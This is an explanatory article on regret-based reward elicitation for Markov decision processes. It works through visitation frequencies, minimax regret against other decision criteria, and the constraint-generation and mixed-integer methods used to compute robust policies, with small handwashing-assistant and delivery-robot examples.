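# Regret-based reward elicitation for Markov decision processes

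## Why is it hard to tell a planner what you want?

Regret-based reward elicitation is a method for planning on a person's behalf when the planning software has only a rough description of what that person wants. It belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions over many steps when their effects are uncertain. Such software needs a reward function, a table of numbers rating how good or bad each action is in each situation, and people find these tables very hard to fill in. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, proposed a way around this in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Their method starts from loose limits on the rewards and looks for a plan that cannot turn out much worse than the best one, whatever the exact rewards are. It then asks the user for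 more detail only where that could improve the guarantee.

### A small planning problem

The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model for step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. One example is helping people with advanced dementia wash their hands. They often lose their way partway through everyday tasks, and a caregiver has to talk them through the steps. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) models a device that does some of this prompting.

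A much smaller version, with invented numbers, has two states: the person is either stalled or finished. While the person is stalled, the device can either wait or give a spoken prompt. The transition probabilities are the chances of moving from one state to another. Here, the person finishes within the next minute with probability 0.75 after a prompt and 0.25 after a wait. Someone who has finished stays finished, and the device does nothing. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Suppose each minute in the finished state is worth 1, a minute of waiting is worth 0, and a prompt is worth −c because it annoys the person.

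A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Always prompt" and "always wait" are the two policies here that involve no chance. The model compares policies by their value, which is the expected total of their discounted rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 every minute forever adds up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

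### Why value is a dot product

One could compute that value by simulating many runs and averaging. There is a more useful way, which counts visits first and brings in the rewards afterwards. For each state s and action a, the visitation frequency f(s,a) is the total discounted probability that the policy is in s and takes a:

f(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

Under "always prompt", the chance that a person who starts out stalled is still stalled is 1 at the start, 0.25 after one minute and 0.0625 after two. Discounting and summing these chances gives the stalled state a frequency of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25. The frequencies of all states must add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 5, so the finished state has the remaining 3.75. For "always wait", the same calculation gives 2.5 for each state.

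| State and action | Reward | f under "always prompt" | f under "always wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled, prompt | −c | 1.25 | 0 |
| Stalled, wait | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Finished, rest | 1 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Value of the policy | | 3.75 − 1.25c | 2.5 |

The last row comes from multiplying each reward by its frequency and adding the results. This works in every MDP with discounting, and the proof takes one step. The value is the sum over time of γ^t times the expected reward at step t, and that expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of r(s,a) times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t. Swapping the order of the two sums leaves each r(s,a) multiplied by the sum over time of γ^t times that probability, which is f(s,a). If r is the list of all rewards and f the list of all frequencies, the policy's value is their dot product, r·f.

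So the value splits into f, which depends only on how the world responds to the policy, and r, which depends only on what the user wants. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so raising c by 0.1 lowers the value of "always prompt" by exactly 0.125, whatever c was before. The difference in value between two policies with frequencies f and g is r·g − r·f, which is also linear in r. If the rewards are uncertain but satisfy linear constraints, finding the rewards under which one policy beats another by the most is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

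The frequencies obey linear rules too. If α(t) is the probability of starting in state t, and P(t|s,a) the probability of moving to t after action a in state s, then every policy satisfies, for each state t,

Σ_a f(t,a) = α(t) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(t|s,a) · f(s,a)

In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Any non-negative f that satisfies these equations gives the frequencies of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability f(s,a) divided by the sum of f(s,a′) over all actions a′. In a state that the policy never visits, any action will do. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) therefore treats a policy and its frequencies as the same object.

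### Where the numbers come from

All of this assumes that r is given. For the real handwashing device, Boger and colleagues set rewards of +300 for a completed handwash, +3 for reaching each step for the first time, and −4, −5 or −7 for a prompt, depending on how specific it was. They based these figures on brief interactions with caregivers, earlier clinical trials and experiments with many versions of the policy, and they said the fine-tuning was still under way. In their computational tests, they also set the reward for calling the caregiver to −1000 to make sure the policy would never do so, rather than to represent anyone's preference.

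Taken literally, and leaving discounting aside, the other figures imply that one finished handwash is worth about 43 of the most specific prompts. A caregiver probably couldn't say whether 43 is more accurate than 20 or 60, since few people hold a view that precise. Regan and Boutilier's first reason for considering rewards hard to specify is that the model requires exact quantities, while people have only rough preferences and trade-offs.

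The size of a reward function adds to the difficulty, because it has one entry for every pair of state and action. The full handwashing model has 20 actions, and its states combine the position of the hands, whether the water is running, the latest and the furthest step completed, the number of prompts so far, the time since the last prompt and several other things. Nobody could assign a reward to each combination, so designers attach rewards to only a few events, which assumes that the user cares about nothing else.

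Then there is the confusion between immediate reward and long-term value. Ask a caregiver how good it is that the person has just picked up the soap, and the answer will probably reflect the clean hands to which soap leads. But the model already counts clean hands, through the visits to the finished state. A reward for the soap that includes them counts them twice. The +3 for each step in the handwashing model could be read either way. Perhaps a half-finished handwash is worth something in itself, or perhaps the steps matter only because they lead to a finished one. (Some kinds of question keep the two apart better than others.)

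Some rewards are hard to get even when no human judgement is involved. Regan and Boutilier point out that in autonomic computing, where software manages a computer system's resources, finding the value of an extra unit of resource can take a lot of computation.

Transition probabilities can often be learned from data, but rewards are harder to learn this way. For some versions of their model, Boger and colleagues refined their estimates of how people respond to prompts with 21 hours of video, covering 600 trials in which human caregivers helped patients. The video shows whether a man picks up the towel after a prompt, but not how much the prompt bothered him or how many prompts his independence is worth. In reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error, the software usually receives a reward signal after every action, as if the signal came from the environment.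 Regan and Boutilier call this observable reward a "convenient fiction". In most applications, somebody had to write the function that produces the signal.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier do allow that a system can learn its rewards from experience when the objective is very simple and involves an observable metric. They add that preferences differ from person to person, so the slow process may have to start again for each user. This practical point seems to me the more important one for software with many users.

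*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives the same reason for focusing on rewards, which is that they are harder to specify than transition probabilities.

### Planning with a set of reward functions

If nobody can supply the exact r, the model can at least record what the user has ruled out. The feasible reward set, written R, contains every reward function that agrees with the information so far. Regan and Boutilier describe it by linear inequalities, R = {r : Cr ≤ d}, where each row of the matrix C, with its entry in d, states one fact about the user. The facts come from several places:

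- An expert may put limits on a single reward, for example that a prompt costs between 0.2 and 0.7.
- A user may say that one situation is better than another, which makes one entry of r at least as large as a second.
- Someone may watch the user act. If the user's own policy has frequencies f and the user acts optimally, then r·f ≥ r·g for every other policy g.

Each inequality rules out some reward functions. Those that remain form a convex region R with flat sides, which Regan and Boutilier assume is bounded. R specifies which reward functions are possible, but not how likely each one is. An imprecise-reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with R in place of the single reward function r. The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution are unchanged.

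The handwashing example shows that a planner may need to know only a little about r. "Always prompt" has value 3.75 − 1.25c, where c is the cost of a prompt, and "always wait" has value 2.5, so prompting is better whenever c is below 1. If the expert's limits of 0.2 and 0.7 are right, no further question about c could change the policy, even though its exact value is unknown. If the limits are instead 0.5 and 1.5, always prompting might be the best policy, or it might be worse than waiting by as much as 0.625. Asking whether c is more than 1 is enough to decide between them, although the answer only narrows c to half of the original interval.

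The method's central idea is that a good policy, often the best one, can be found while much of the reward function remains unknown. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest max regret, which is a policy's largest possible shortfall against the best policy. If max regret is zero, the policy is optimal for every reward function left in R, including the user's true one. In their experiments, max regret fell very quickly as answers came in, and they report that very little reward information was enough to find provably optimal policies.

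### From single decisions to sequences

The idea is older than its use in MDPs. Decision theorists had long used minimax regret for uncertainty about the state of the world. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier applied it to uncertainty about the user's utility function, a use they had not found in the decision analysis literature. In their one-shot problems, the software picks one decision d from a list, and an outcome s, with utility u(s) to the user, follows with probability Pr_d(s). The expected utility of d is the sum of Pr_d(s)·u(s) over all outcomes. This is again a dot product, with outcome probabilities in place of an MDP's visitation frequencies.

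To narrow down u, they used standard gambles. The user chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise. If the user prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above l on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated auction with 27 possible decisions and 8 outcomes, their best strategy for choosing questions brought the average guaranteed limit on loss below 0.1 within 20 questions. The true loss fell below 0.1 after only five, so the recommendations were much better than the guarantee. However, the "users" were randomly drawn utility functions, and a program answered for them without error.

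Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, applied the approach to much larger choices. One test problem, renting a car, had 26 attributes and almost 62 billion combinations of their values. Eighty questions cut the worst-case loss from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%, again with simulated users. They also explained why partial information can be enough. Preferences among cars that no agency offers are irrelevant, and so are fine distinctions among cars that have already been ruled out. Past some point, a slightly better car is not worth another question. The first two arguments apply directly to MDPs. If no sensible policy visits a state, the reward there is weighted by a frequency of zero, so nobody needs to ask about it.

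A customer can judge a rental car as a complete outcome, but in a sequential problem a reward covers only a single step, which is why people confuse it with long-term value. An error in one utility also counts at most once in a one-shot decision, in proportion to the probability of that outcome, whereas in an MDP an error in a reward counts each time the policy visits the state. For example, an error of 0.1 in the reward for a finished minute shifts the value of "always prompt" by 0.375.

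The largest change is the number of options. Wang and Boutilier could compare every decision with every other by solving one linear program per ordered pair. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 5^10 deterministic policies, nearly ten million, so comparing every pair would take about 95 trillion linear programs. Visitation frequencies avoid these comparisons because the flow equations describe all the policies at once, with one equation per state.

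## Why minimise regret rather than guard against the worst outcome?

In the handwashing example, the 0.625 that always prompting might lose against waiting is that policy's max regret. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier define it in stages. Take a policy with visitation frequencies f and a single reward function r. The regret of f under r is the value it loses against the best policy for r, where g ranges over all policies:

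Regret(f, r) = max_g (r·g − r·f)

The max regret of f is its largest regret over the feasible reward set R:

MR(f, R) = max_{r in R} Regret(f, r)

Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy can achieve:

MMR(R) = min_f MR(f, R)

One can picture this as a game. The chooser picks f. An adversary who knows f then picks the reward function in R under which f loses most, along with the best policy for that reward function. This pair is the witness. Nobody thinks the user is out to embarrass the software. The point of the adversary is that a policy which survives the worst pick survives all the others too. If f has max regret δ, then r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R, so no policy beats f by more than δ in expected value, whatever the user's true rewards are. (Cumulative regret in online learning is a different quantity: the total reward a learner gives up over many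 rounds while it finds out what works.)

### Three deliveries

Suppose a robot makes one of three deliveries and then stops. A policy is three probabilities, one for each delivery, which are also its visitation frequencies. The reward lies in [0, 10] for delivery A, [4, 6] for B and [−20, 0] for C, and each reward can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

Maximin picks the policy with the best worst-case value. The worst cases are 0 for A, 4 for B and −20 for C, so maximin chooses B. But A and B have the same max regret, 6, while C's is 30. B's is 6 because A might be worth 10 when B is worth 4, and A's is 6 because A might be worth nothing when B is worth 6.

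The robot can lower its max regret by tossing a coin. Suppose it delivers A with probability p and B otherwise. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, it loses 6 whenever it delivers B, or 6(1 − p) on average. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, it loses 6p on average. Max regret is the larger of these two averages, and it is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 3. Giving C a positive probability q raises max regret above 3, because the two average losses then add up to 6 + 50q and the larger one is at least 3 + 25q.

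The economist Charles Manski gives a general formula for two options with interval bounds. With lower bounds L and upper bounds U, Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, assigns B the share

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

which here is 6/12. His planner is choosing between two medical treatments or policies for a whole population, and can give some people one and the rest the other. Splitting the population guarantees that some people get the worse treatment, but it limits how much the population as a whole can lose.

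If a robot has only one parcel to deliver, its user gets either A or B and may lose the full 6. The guarantee applies only to the expected loss, which is 3 when averaged over the coin toss.

Randomising also looks odd from a Bayesian point of view. Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced the minimax regret rule, pointed out that someone with definite probabilities can never strictly prefer a mixture to all of the options in it, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) therefore presents mixtures as useful only to people who decline to assign such probabilities. In the delivery game, the coin helps because the adversary has to fix the rewards before it lands.

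### What the other criteria need and what they promise

Maximin needs the same information as minimax regret, R, and is easier to compute. It also guarantees a minimum value, which for B is 4. The even mixture of A and B has an expected value of only 2 if A is worth 0 and B is worth 4, so a user who cannot tolerate a reward below 4 should prefer B. Minimax regret limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, but even the best policy might be poor.

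Maximin can base its choice entirely on a case in which no policy can achieve much. Suppose the robot must commit to one delivery, A or B, and only two reward functions are possible. Under the first, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Under the second, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6. Maximin picks B, because B's worst case is 4 and A's is 0. If the customer adds a tip of 10 in the second case, whichever delivery the robot makes, A's worst case rises to 10 while B's is still 4, so maximin switches to A. But the tip has not changed what the robot gains or loses by choosing one delivery over the other. Regret depends only on differences between policies under the same rewards, so the tip cancels out.

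John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Under the relevant axiom, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls "bonus invariance", adding a constant to every payoff in one state of the world should not change the choice.

Savage gives a more striking example, taken from Hodges and Lehmann. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, then announces a number x between 0 and 1. The person pays a fine of (1 − x)² if the next toss is heads, or x² if it is tails. The expected fine is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is unavoidable and is largest, at 1/4, for a fair coin. Announcing 1/2 keeps the expected fine at exactly 1/4 for every coin, and any other rule has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. Under maximin, the person therefore announces 1/2 even after a thousand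 heads in a row. Regret excludes the unavoidable term, and the minimax regret rule uses the tosses. Its expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 after 100 tosses, compared with up to 0.25 for always announcing 1/2.

A criterion that can leave that much evidence unused is a poor basis for deciding what to ask a user. Whether minimising regret always avoids this flaw is disputed. Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015) discusses a 1992 paper in which Parmigiani suggested that regret has the same flaw.

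The coin example also counts against minimax regret. The obvious estimate of p is the fraction of heads observed. With about 100,000 tosses, the minimax regret rule has a worst-case loss 0.64% smaller than that of the obvious estimate, but it does worse whenever p is more than about 0.04 from 1/2. Most people would choose the obvious estimate. Savage concluded that the minimax rule is "at best a rule of thumb", and in his 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

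Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules' average performance by drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. Minimax regret had a small advantage, with an average cost of 0.329 against 0.343 for minimising the worst-case cost. Regan and Boutilier found a large advantage for minimax regret in randomly generated MDPs, where they measured how much each policy lost under the true rewards.

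Maximising expected value needs a prior, a probability distribution over R. Under a uniform prior, A and B both average 5 and C averages −10, so the robot can deliver either A or B. If the prior leans slightly towards high values of A, the robot should deliver A. This approach gives the user the highest possible average, provided the prior is right. Boutilier and colleagues argue that good priors over the utility functions of a wide class of users are hard to construct, and that a good average is "cold comfort" to someone whose own recommendation was far from optimal. They mention procurement, where clients of automated elicitation systems wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing.

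Minimax regret is closer to Bayesian planning than it looks. Under any prior on R, the expected loss of the minimax regret policy is at most its max regret, because an average can't exceed a maximum. In the delivery problem, a Bayesian could therefore improve on the coin toss by at most 3. Anderson and Zachary also note that minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost, because the best achievable result in each scenario doesn't depend on what one chooses. So the method differs from Bayesian planning in minimising the maximum regret rather than the expected regret.

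Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, propose a criterion that trades off optimism against pessimism. It also starts from a prior. The planner chooses a small probability ε, then finds the policy with the largest y such that its value is at least y with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose the robot must commit to one delivery and the prior is uniform. At ε = 0.1, y is 1 for A and 4.2 for B, so the criterion selects B. As ε approaches zero, the criterion becomes maximin, and above ε = 0.5 it selects A. The policy's value can still fall below y with probability up to ε, and the criterion does not limit the loss relative to the best policy.

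| Criterion | Information needed | Guarantee | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | R | Expected value of at least 4 | B |
| Expected value | A prior over R | Highest average under that prior | A or B, tied at 5 |
| Percentile | A prior over R, and ε | A floor that holds with probability 1 − ε | B, for ε = 0.1 and a single delivery |
| Minimax regret | R | Expected loss of at most 3 against the best policy | A or B, with probability 1/2 each |

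### Options that nobody takes

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. For example, the robot might also have an option D, which earns A's reward twice but carries a known penalty of 8. D is worth 2r(A) − 8, which ranges from −8 to 12, and it beats A only if A is worth more than 8.

As before, we deliver A with probability p and B otherwise. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, the best option is now D, worth 12, so the average loss is 12 − 10p − 4(1 − p), or 8 − 6p. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, the average loss is still 6p. The two losses are equal at p = 2/3, where both are 4. Giving D probability d would raise their sum from 8 to 8 + 6d, so D gets no probability. Yet adding D as an option raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 2/3 and minimax regret from 3 to 4. Maximin still chooses B, and the uniform prior still rates A and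 B at 5, with D at 2.

This violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage credits the objection to Herman Chernoff and shows that the effect can be more drastic, where the new choice includes neither the added option nor any option from the old choice.

The increase from 3 to 4 is easy to defend. With D available, a user for whom A is worth 10 could have had 12, so there is more to lose. The change in probability is harder to justify, because D's existence is no evidence about whether A is better than B.

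People can also manipulate a minimax regret decision by adding options. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner selects from projects X, Y and Z and builds only Y. If Z had never been proposed, the planner would have built both X and Y. A firm whose project competes with X could therefore profit from submitting another project that it expects the planner to reject. Anderson and Zachary also prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can make it the minimax regret choice.

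Even pairwise choices can form a cycle. Suppose the rewards for X, Y and Z are (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) or (1, 3, 0), and the chooser must pick one option without randomising. Between X and Y, X has a max regret of 2 and Y has 3, so X is chosen. Similarly, Y is chosen over Z, and Z over X.

The defence begins with the fact that anyone who wants to use regret without a prior has to accept some dependence on the other options. Savage observed that a person who can rank all acts in a single order and obeys the sure-thing principle (roughly, an act that is preferable whether or not some event happens is preferable overall) is acting on a set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove a version of this for regret. With at least three options to choose from, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies the independence principle amounts to minimising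 expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

This dependence has limits. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses weaker requirements that minimax regret does meet. Under one of them, a new option that never does strictly better than everything already available may be chosen itself, but may not otherwise change the choice. For example, C is never worth more than 0 and B is never worth less than 4, so removing C changes nothing. The requirement does not cover D, which is the best option whenever A is worth more than 8.

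Stoye treats violations of the stronger principle as the mark of ambiguity, meaning that the person has no single set of probabilities to act on. On this view, we should expect the shift from 1/2 to 2/3 from someone who doesn't know how likely A is to be worth 10. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that a ranking cannot describe a regret minimiser, and that the formal theory therefore needs a function that gives the person's choice from each possible list.

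Stoye's condition is especially helpful for elicitation. An unused option can change the choice only if it is strictly best for some reward function still in R, and R shrinks with every informative answer. Once the user has said that A is worth no more than 8, D can no longer affect the choice.

The distortion in the example is also fairly mild. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 1/2 to each of the two reward functions that determine the solution, (10, 4) and (0, 6) for A and B. Both deliveries then average 5, with or without D, so the Bayesian would be indifferent between a probability of 1/2 and 2/3. Using 2/3 when D isn't on offer raises max regret from 3 to 4. The distortion could be worse in other problems.

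Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the objection but spend more effort answering a different one, that minimax regret is too cautious. They reply that a few questions usually reduce max regret to a very low level. They add that regret here measures the system's uncertainty about what the user wants, not anyone's feelings, and that any such system has to represent this uncertainty somehow. These are good answers to the second objection, but they don't explain why D should affect the choice between A and B.

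In a sequential problem, options also disappear as time passes. If D becomes unavailable before the robot sets off, recomputing the policy moves the probability of A from 2/3 back to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier measure regret for whole policies from the starting distribution, so such a reversal arises only if the software replans partway through. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses Stoye's condition and two others to characterise a form of minimax regret that stays consistent as data arrive.

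### Dependence on the initial bounds

Minimax regret avoids the need for a prior, but someone still has to set the bounds of R. If the expert had put the upper bound for A at 16 instead of 10, the probability of A would have been 2/3 and minimax regret 4, the same as when D was added. The change would also have mattered under a uniform prior, raising A's average from 5 to 8. But unlike a bound, a prior can treat extreme values as unlikely.

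Only a few extreme cases matter, too. Anderson and Zachary show that when the decision is a point in an n-dimensional convex set and the solution is unique, at most n + 1 scenarios determine it. The three delivery probabilities add up to 1, which leaves two dimensions, so at most three reward functions could matter. In fact, (10, 4) and (0, 6) are enough, with any feasible value for C. Anderson and Zachary object that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on a few equally arbitrary scenarios.

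Setting the bounds too narrow is the more dangerous mistake. If B is really worth 2 and A is worth 10, the even mixture loses 4 on average, which is more than the guaranteed maximum. Manski therefore insists that the list of possible states must be credible, and he concedes that decision theory cannot deal with possibilities nobody has listed.

Bounds that are too wide are safer, but the first policy may hedge against rewards that no real user has. Elicitation can correct this, unlike one-off planning, because the user's answers can replace the bounds that matter. Once the answers reduce max regret to zero, the policy is optimal for every reward in R. It is then also a best choice under maximin, under any prior on R and under the percentile criterion, so the robot can follow it whichever criterion is used.

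## How is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret computed?

The example with three deliveries and two awkward reward functions was small enough to find the half-and-half policy by hand. An MDP with many states needs a more systematic method. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* starts with a linear program that has far too many constraints to write down, then finds the few that matter.

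### A linear program with too many constraints

The linear program replaces the adversary's choice of r and g with one extra number, δ, which stands for the max regret of f:

minimise δ, choosing f and δ, subject to

r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R

f must also satisfy the flow equations and f ≥ 0, so that it describes a real policy. The constraints require δ to be at least the max regret of f, and minimising δ makes the two equal. Every constraint is linear because, for a given g and r, r·g is a fixed number and r·f is linear in f.

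There are infinitely many such pairs, but most are redundant. For a given r, only the best policy for r matters, because any other g gives a weaker constraint. Only the corners of R matter, because with f and g fixed, r·g − r·f is linear in r and so is largest at a corner. That leaves one constraint per corner, which is a finite number but can still be too many to be practical. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards. If each has its own lower and upper bound, R is a box with 2^50 corners, or more than a quadrillion.

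The problem is difficult only because of the number of possible reward functions. If we knew that the user's reward function was one of 20, we could solve 20 ordinary MDPs, write 20 constraints and give the result to a standard solver.

### Adding constraints as they are needed

At the solution, only a few constraints actually hold δ up. To find them, Regan and Boutilier use Benders' decomposition, a technique from 1962 for solving large optimisation problems in pieces. They keep a list of pairs (g, r), which can start out empty, and repeat these steps:

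1. Solve the master problem, which is the linear program with constraints only for the pairs on the list. This gives a policy f and a value for δ.
2. Solve the subproblem, which is to find the max regret of f over the whole of R, together with the witness that causes it.
3. If the max regret equals δ, stop. No pair outside the list can hurt f more than the pairs on it, so f is optimal.
4. Otherwise, the witness gives the constraint that f violates by the most. Add it to the list and return to step 1.

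The delivery problem takes three rounds if the robot starts with A and δ cannot be negative. C plays no part, so the table leaves out its reward.

| Round | Policy from the master problem | δ | Witness | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | A worth 0, B worth 6; deliver B | 6 |
| 2 | B | 0 | A worth 10, B worth 4; deliver A | 6 |
| 3 | A or B, with probability 1/2 each | 3 | Either of the above | 3 |

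By the third round, the list includes both reward functions that determined the result of the hand calculation. Two of the eight corners of the box of possible rewards were enough.

Each round also gives a lower and an upper limit on the minimax regret. In the master problem, the adversary can use only the pairs on the list, so δ is never more than the true minimax regret, while the max regret of f is never less. After the second round, for instance, minimax regret is between 0 and 6. One can therefore stop early and know how much continuing might still lower the max regret. In 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the two limits shrank very quickly at first, and that the method needed relatively few constraints in the end.

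### The expensive step

The master problem is little more than an ordinary MDP, and a solver solves it quickly. The slow part is the subproblem, which maximises r·g − r·f over r and g together. Both are unknown, so the term r·g isn't linear.

Alternating between two simpler problems can fail to find the largest regret. This method solves an ordinary MDP to find the best policy g for fixed rewards r, then solves a linear program to find the worst r for that g, and repeats. Suppose the robot delivers A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and the search starts from rewards of 10 for A and 4 for B. The best policy for these rewards is always to deliver A, and the worst rewards for comparing the robot's policy with that one are again 10 and 4. The search therefore stops at a regret of 2.4, although rewards of 0 for A and 6 for B would give 3.6.

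For an exact answer, Regan and Boutilier describe the adversary's policy with yes-or-no variables. I(s,a) is 1 if the adversary takes action a in state s and 0 if not, and each state has exactly one 1. V(s) is the value that the adversary gets from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking a in s and continuing from there:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ_t P(t|s,a) · V(t)

V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M(s,a) · (1 − I(s,a))

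The number M(s,a) is large enough that the second line has no effect when I(s,a) is 0. When I(s,a) is 1, the line becomes V(s) ≤ Q(s,a), so the adversary can claim no more than the value of the chosen action. The program then maximises Σ_s α(s)·V(s) − r·f, with r in R. It is a mixed-integer program because everything is linear except the requirement that each I(s,a) be 0 or 1. Solvers handle such programs by fixing some of the variables, calculating a limit on how high the objective could then be, and discarding combinations that cannot beat the best solution found so far. The number of combinations can be very large because there is one 0-or-1 variable for each state-action pair.

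The linear relaxation lets each I(s,a) be a fraction instead of only 0 or 1. This makes the program fast to solve, but V is no longer a valid value function. For example, if I(s,a) is 1/5 for each of five actions, V(s) can exceed every Q(s,a) by up to four-fifths of the corresponding M(s,a). Regan and Boutilier therefore discard V and keep only r, which is still a feasible reward function. They then solve the ordinary MDP for r to find f's actual regret under r.

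The loss is real but may not be the largest. The stopping test can therefore succeed too early, and δ may be lower than the true minimax regret. A user promised a loss of at most 3 might then lose 4. This flaw is serious in a guarantee but less so if the aim is only to decide what to ask next, which was Regan and Boutilier's main interest. Solving the exact subproblem once, for the final policy, would restore a valid limit on the loss.

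Regan and Boutilier timed both methods on random MDPs with five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Computing time for the exact method grew faster than the number of states, and they concluded that it was feasible only for small MDPs. The relaxation was much faster. Over 100 runs, its average relative error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and its average error in max regret did not grow with the number of states. Individual errors could be larger than these averages, and the errors could be measured only on MDPs small enough to solve exactly. For a problem of allocating resources to servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, they used only the relaxation, and each minimax regret computation took less than three seconds.

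### Hard instances and coin tosses

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that any exact method is fast in every case. Regan and Boutilier report that Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax regret policy for an imprecise-reward MDP is NP-hard. A method that solved all these problems in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size, would therefore yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists expect is false. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so it gives little information about how long a typical one takes.

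In a family of problems related to MDPs, allowing randomised solutions can make it easier to minimise max regret, even though it adds infinitely many options. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) considers choices such as which roads to include in a route. Many of these problems are easy when the costs are known but NP-hard when the goal is to find the single solution with the smallest max regret. The paper shows that they become easy again with randomisation, provided each cost has its own interval or the possible costs form a finite list. For general convex sets of costs, the problem is NP-hard even with randomisation. The easy case doesn't cover MDPs in general, because it requires each item, such as a road, to be either included or left out, and a visitation frequency can take many values.

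Minimising max regret can also require a randomised policy. For a known reward function, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the value r·f is linear in f and so is largest at a corner of the set of possible frequencies, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Max regret is the largest of many linear functions of f, so it is shaped like a bowl with flat sides, and its lowest point may lie between the corners. In the delivery problem, the lowest point is halfway between corners A and B.

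However, a little randomising is often enough. Counting the variables and equations in the linear program shows that some optimal policy uses at most m − 1 actions beyond one per state, where m is the number of witness constraints that hold with equality at that solution. This assumes that the policy visits every state. When m = 2, the policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

### Why not work backwards, one stage at a time?

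Dynamic programming is the usual way to solve an ordinary MDP. It finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow, which avoids comparing whole policies. That would be very useful here, but the method is difficult to apply because the adversary has to choose one reward function and keep it.

Suppose the robot makes two rounds of deliveries, with A or B in each round, and cannot choose at random. The rewards are unknown but the same in both rounds. Delivering A twice loses 12 when A is worth 0 and B is worth 6. Delivering B twice loses 12 when A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Delivering each once loses only 6 in either case, so mixing is better. But adding up the worst-case loss from each round gives 12 for all four plans, because either delivery could lose 6 in each round. For the mixed plans, the loss can reach 12 only if the rewards change between rounds.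 Regan and Boutilier rejected dynamic programming because it gives the adversary too much power in this way.

The problem might be avoidable if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that fixing the parameters for one state and action leaves those for all others free. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues wrote in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that they had been unable to exploit independence for minimax regret. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) argued in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that it could be done.

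Rigter and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, and the process runs without discounting until it reaches a goal. Let C(s,a) be the expected cost of action a in state s, π(s,a) the probability that the policy takes a in s, and V*(s) the lowest achievable expected cost from s to a goal. Their regret Bellman equation is

reg(s) = Σ_a π(s,a) · [gap(s,a) + Σ_t P(t|s,a) · reg(t)]

gap(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ_t P(t|s,a) · V*(t) − V*(s)

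The gap is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Adding the gaps along a path cancels every V* except the first, leaving the policy's cost minus the best cost, which is the policy's regret. The equation is exact for a fixed policy that reaches a goal in a known MDP.

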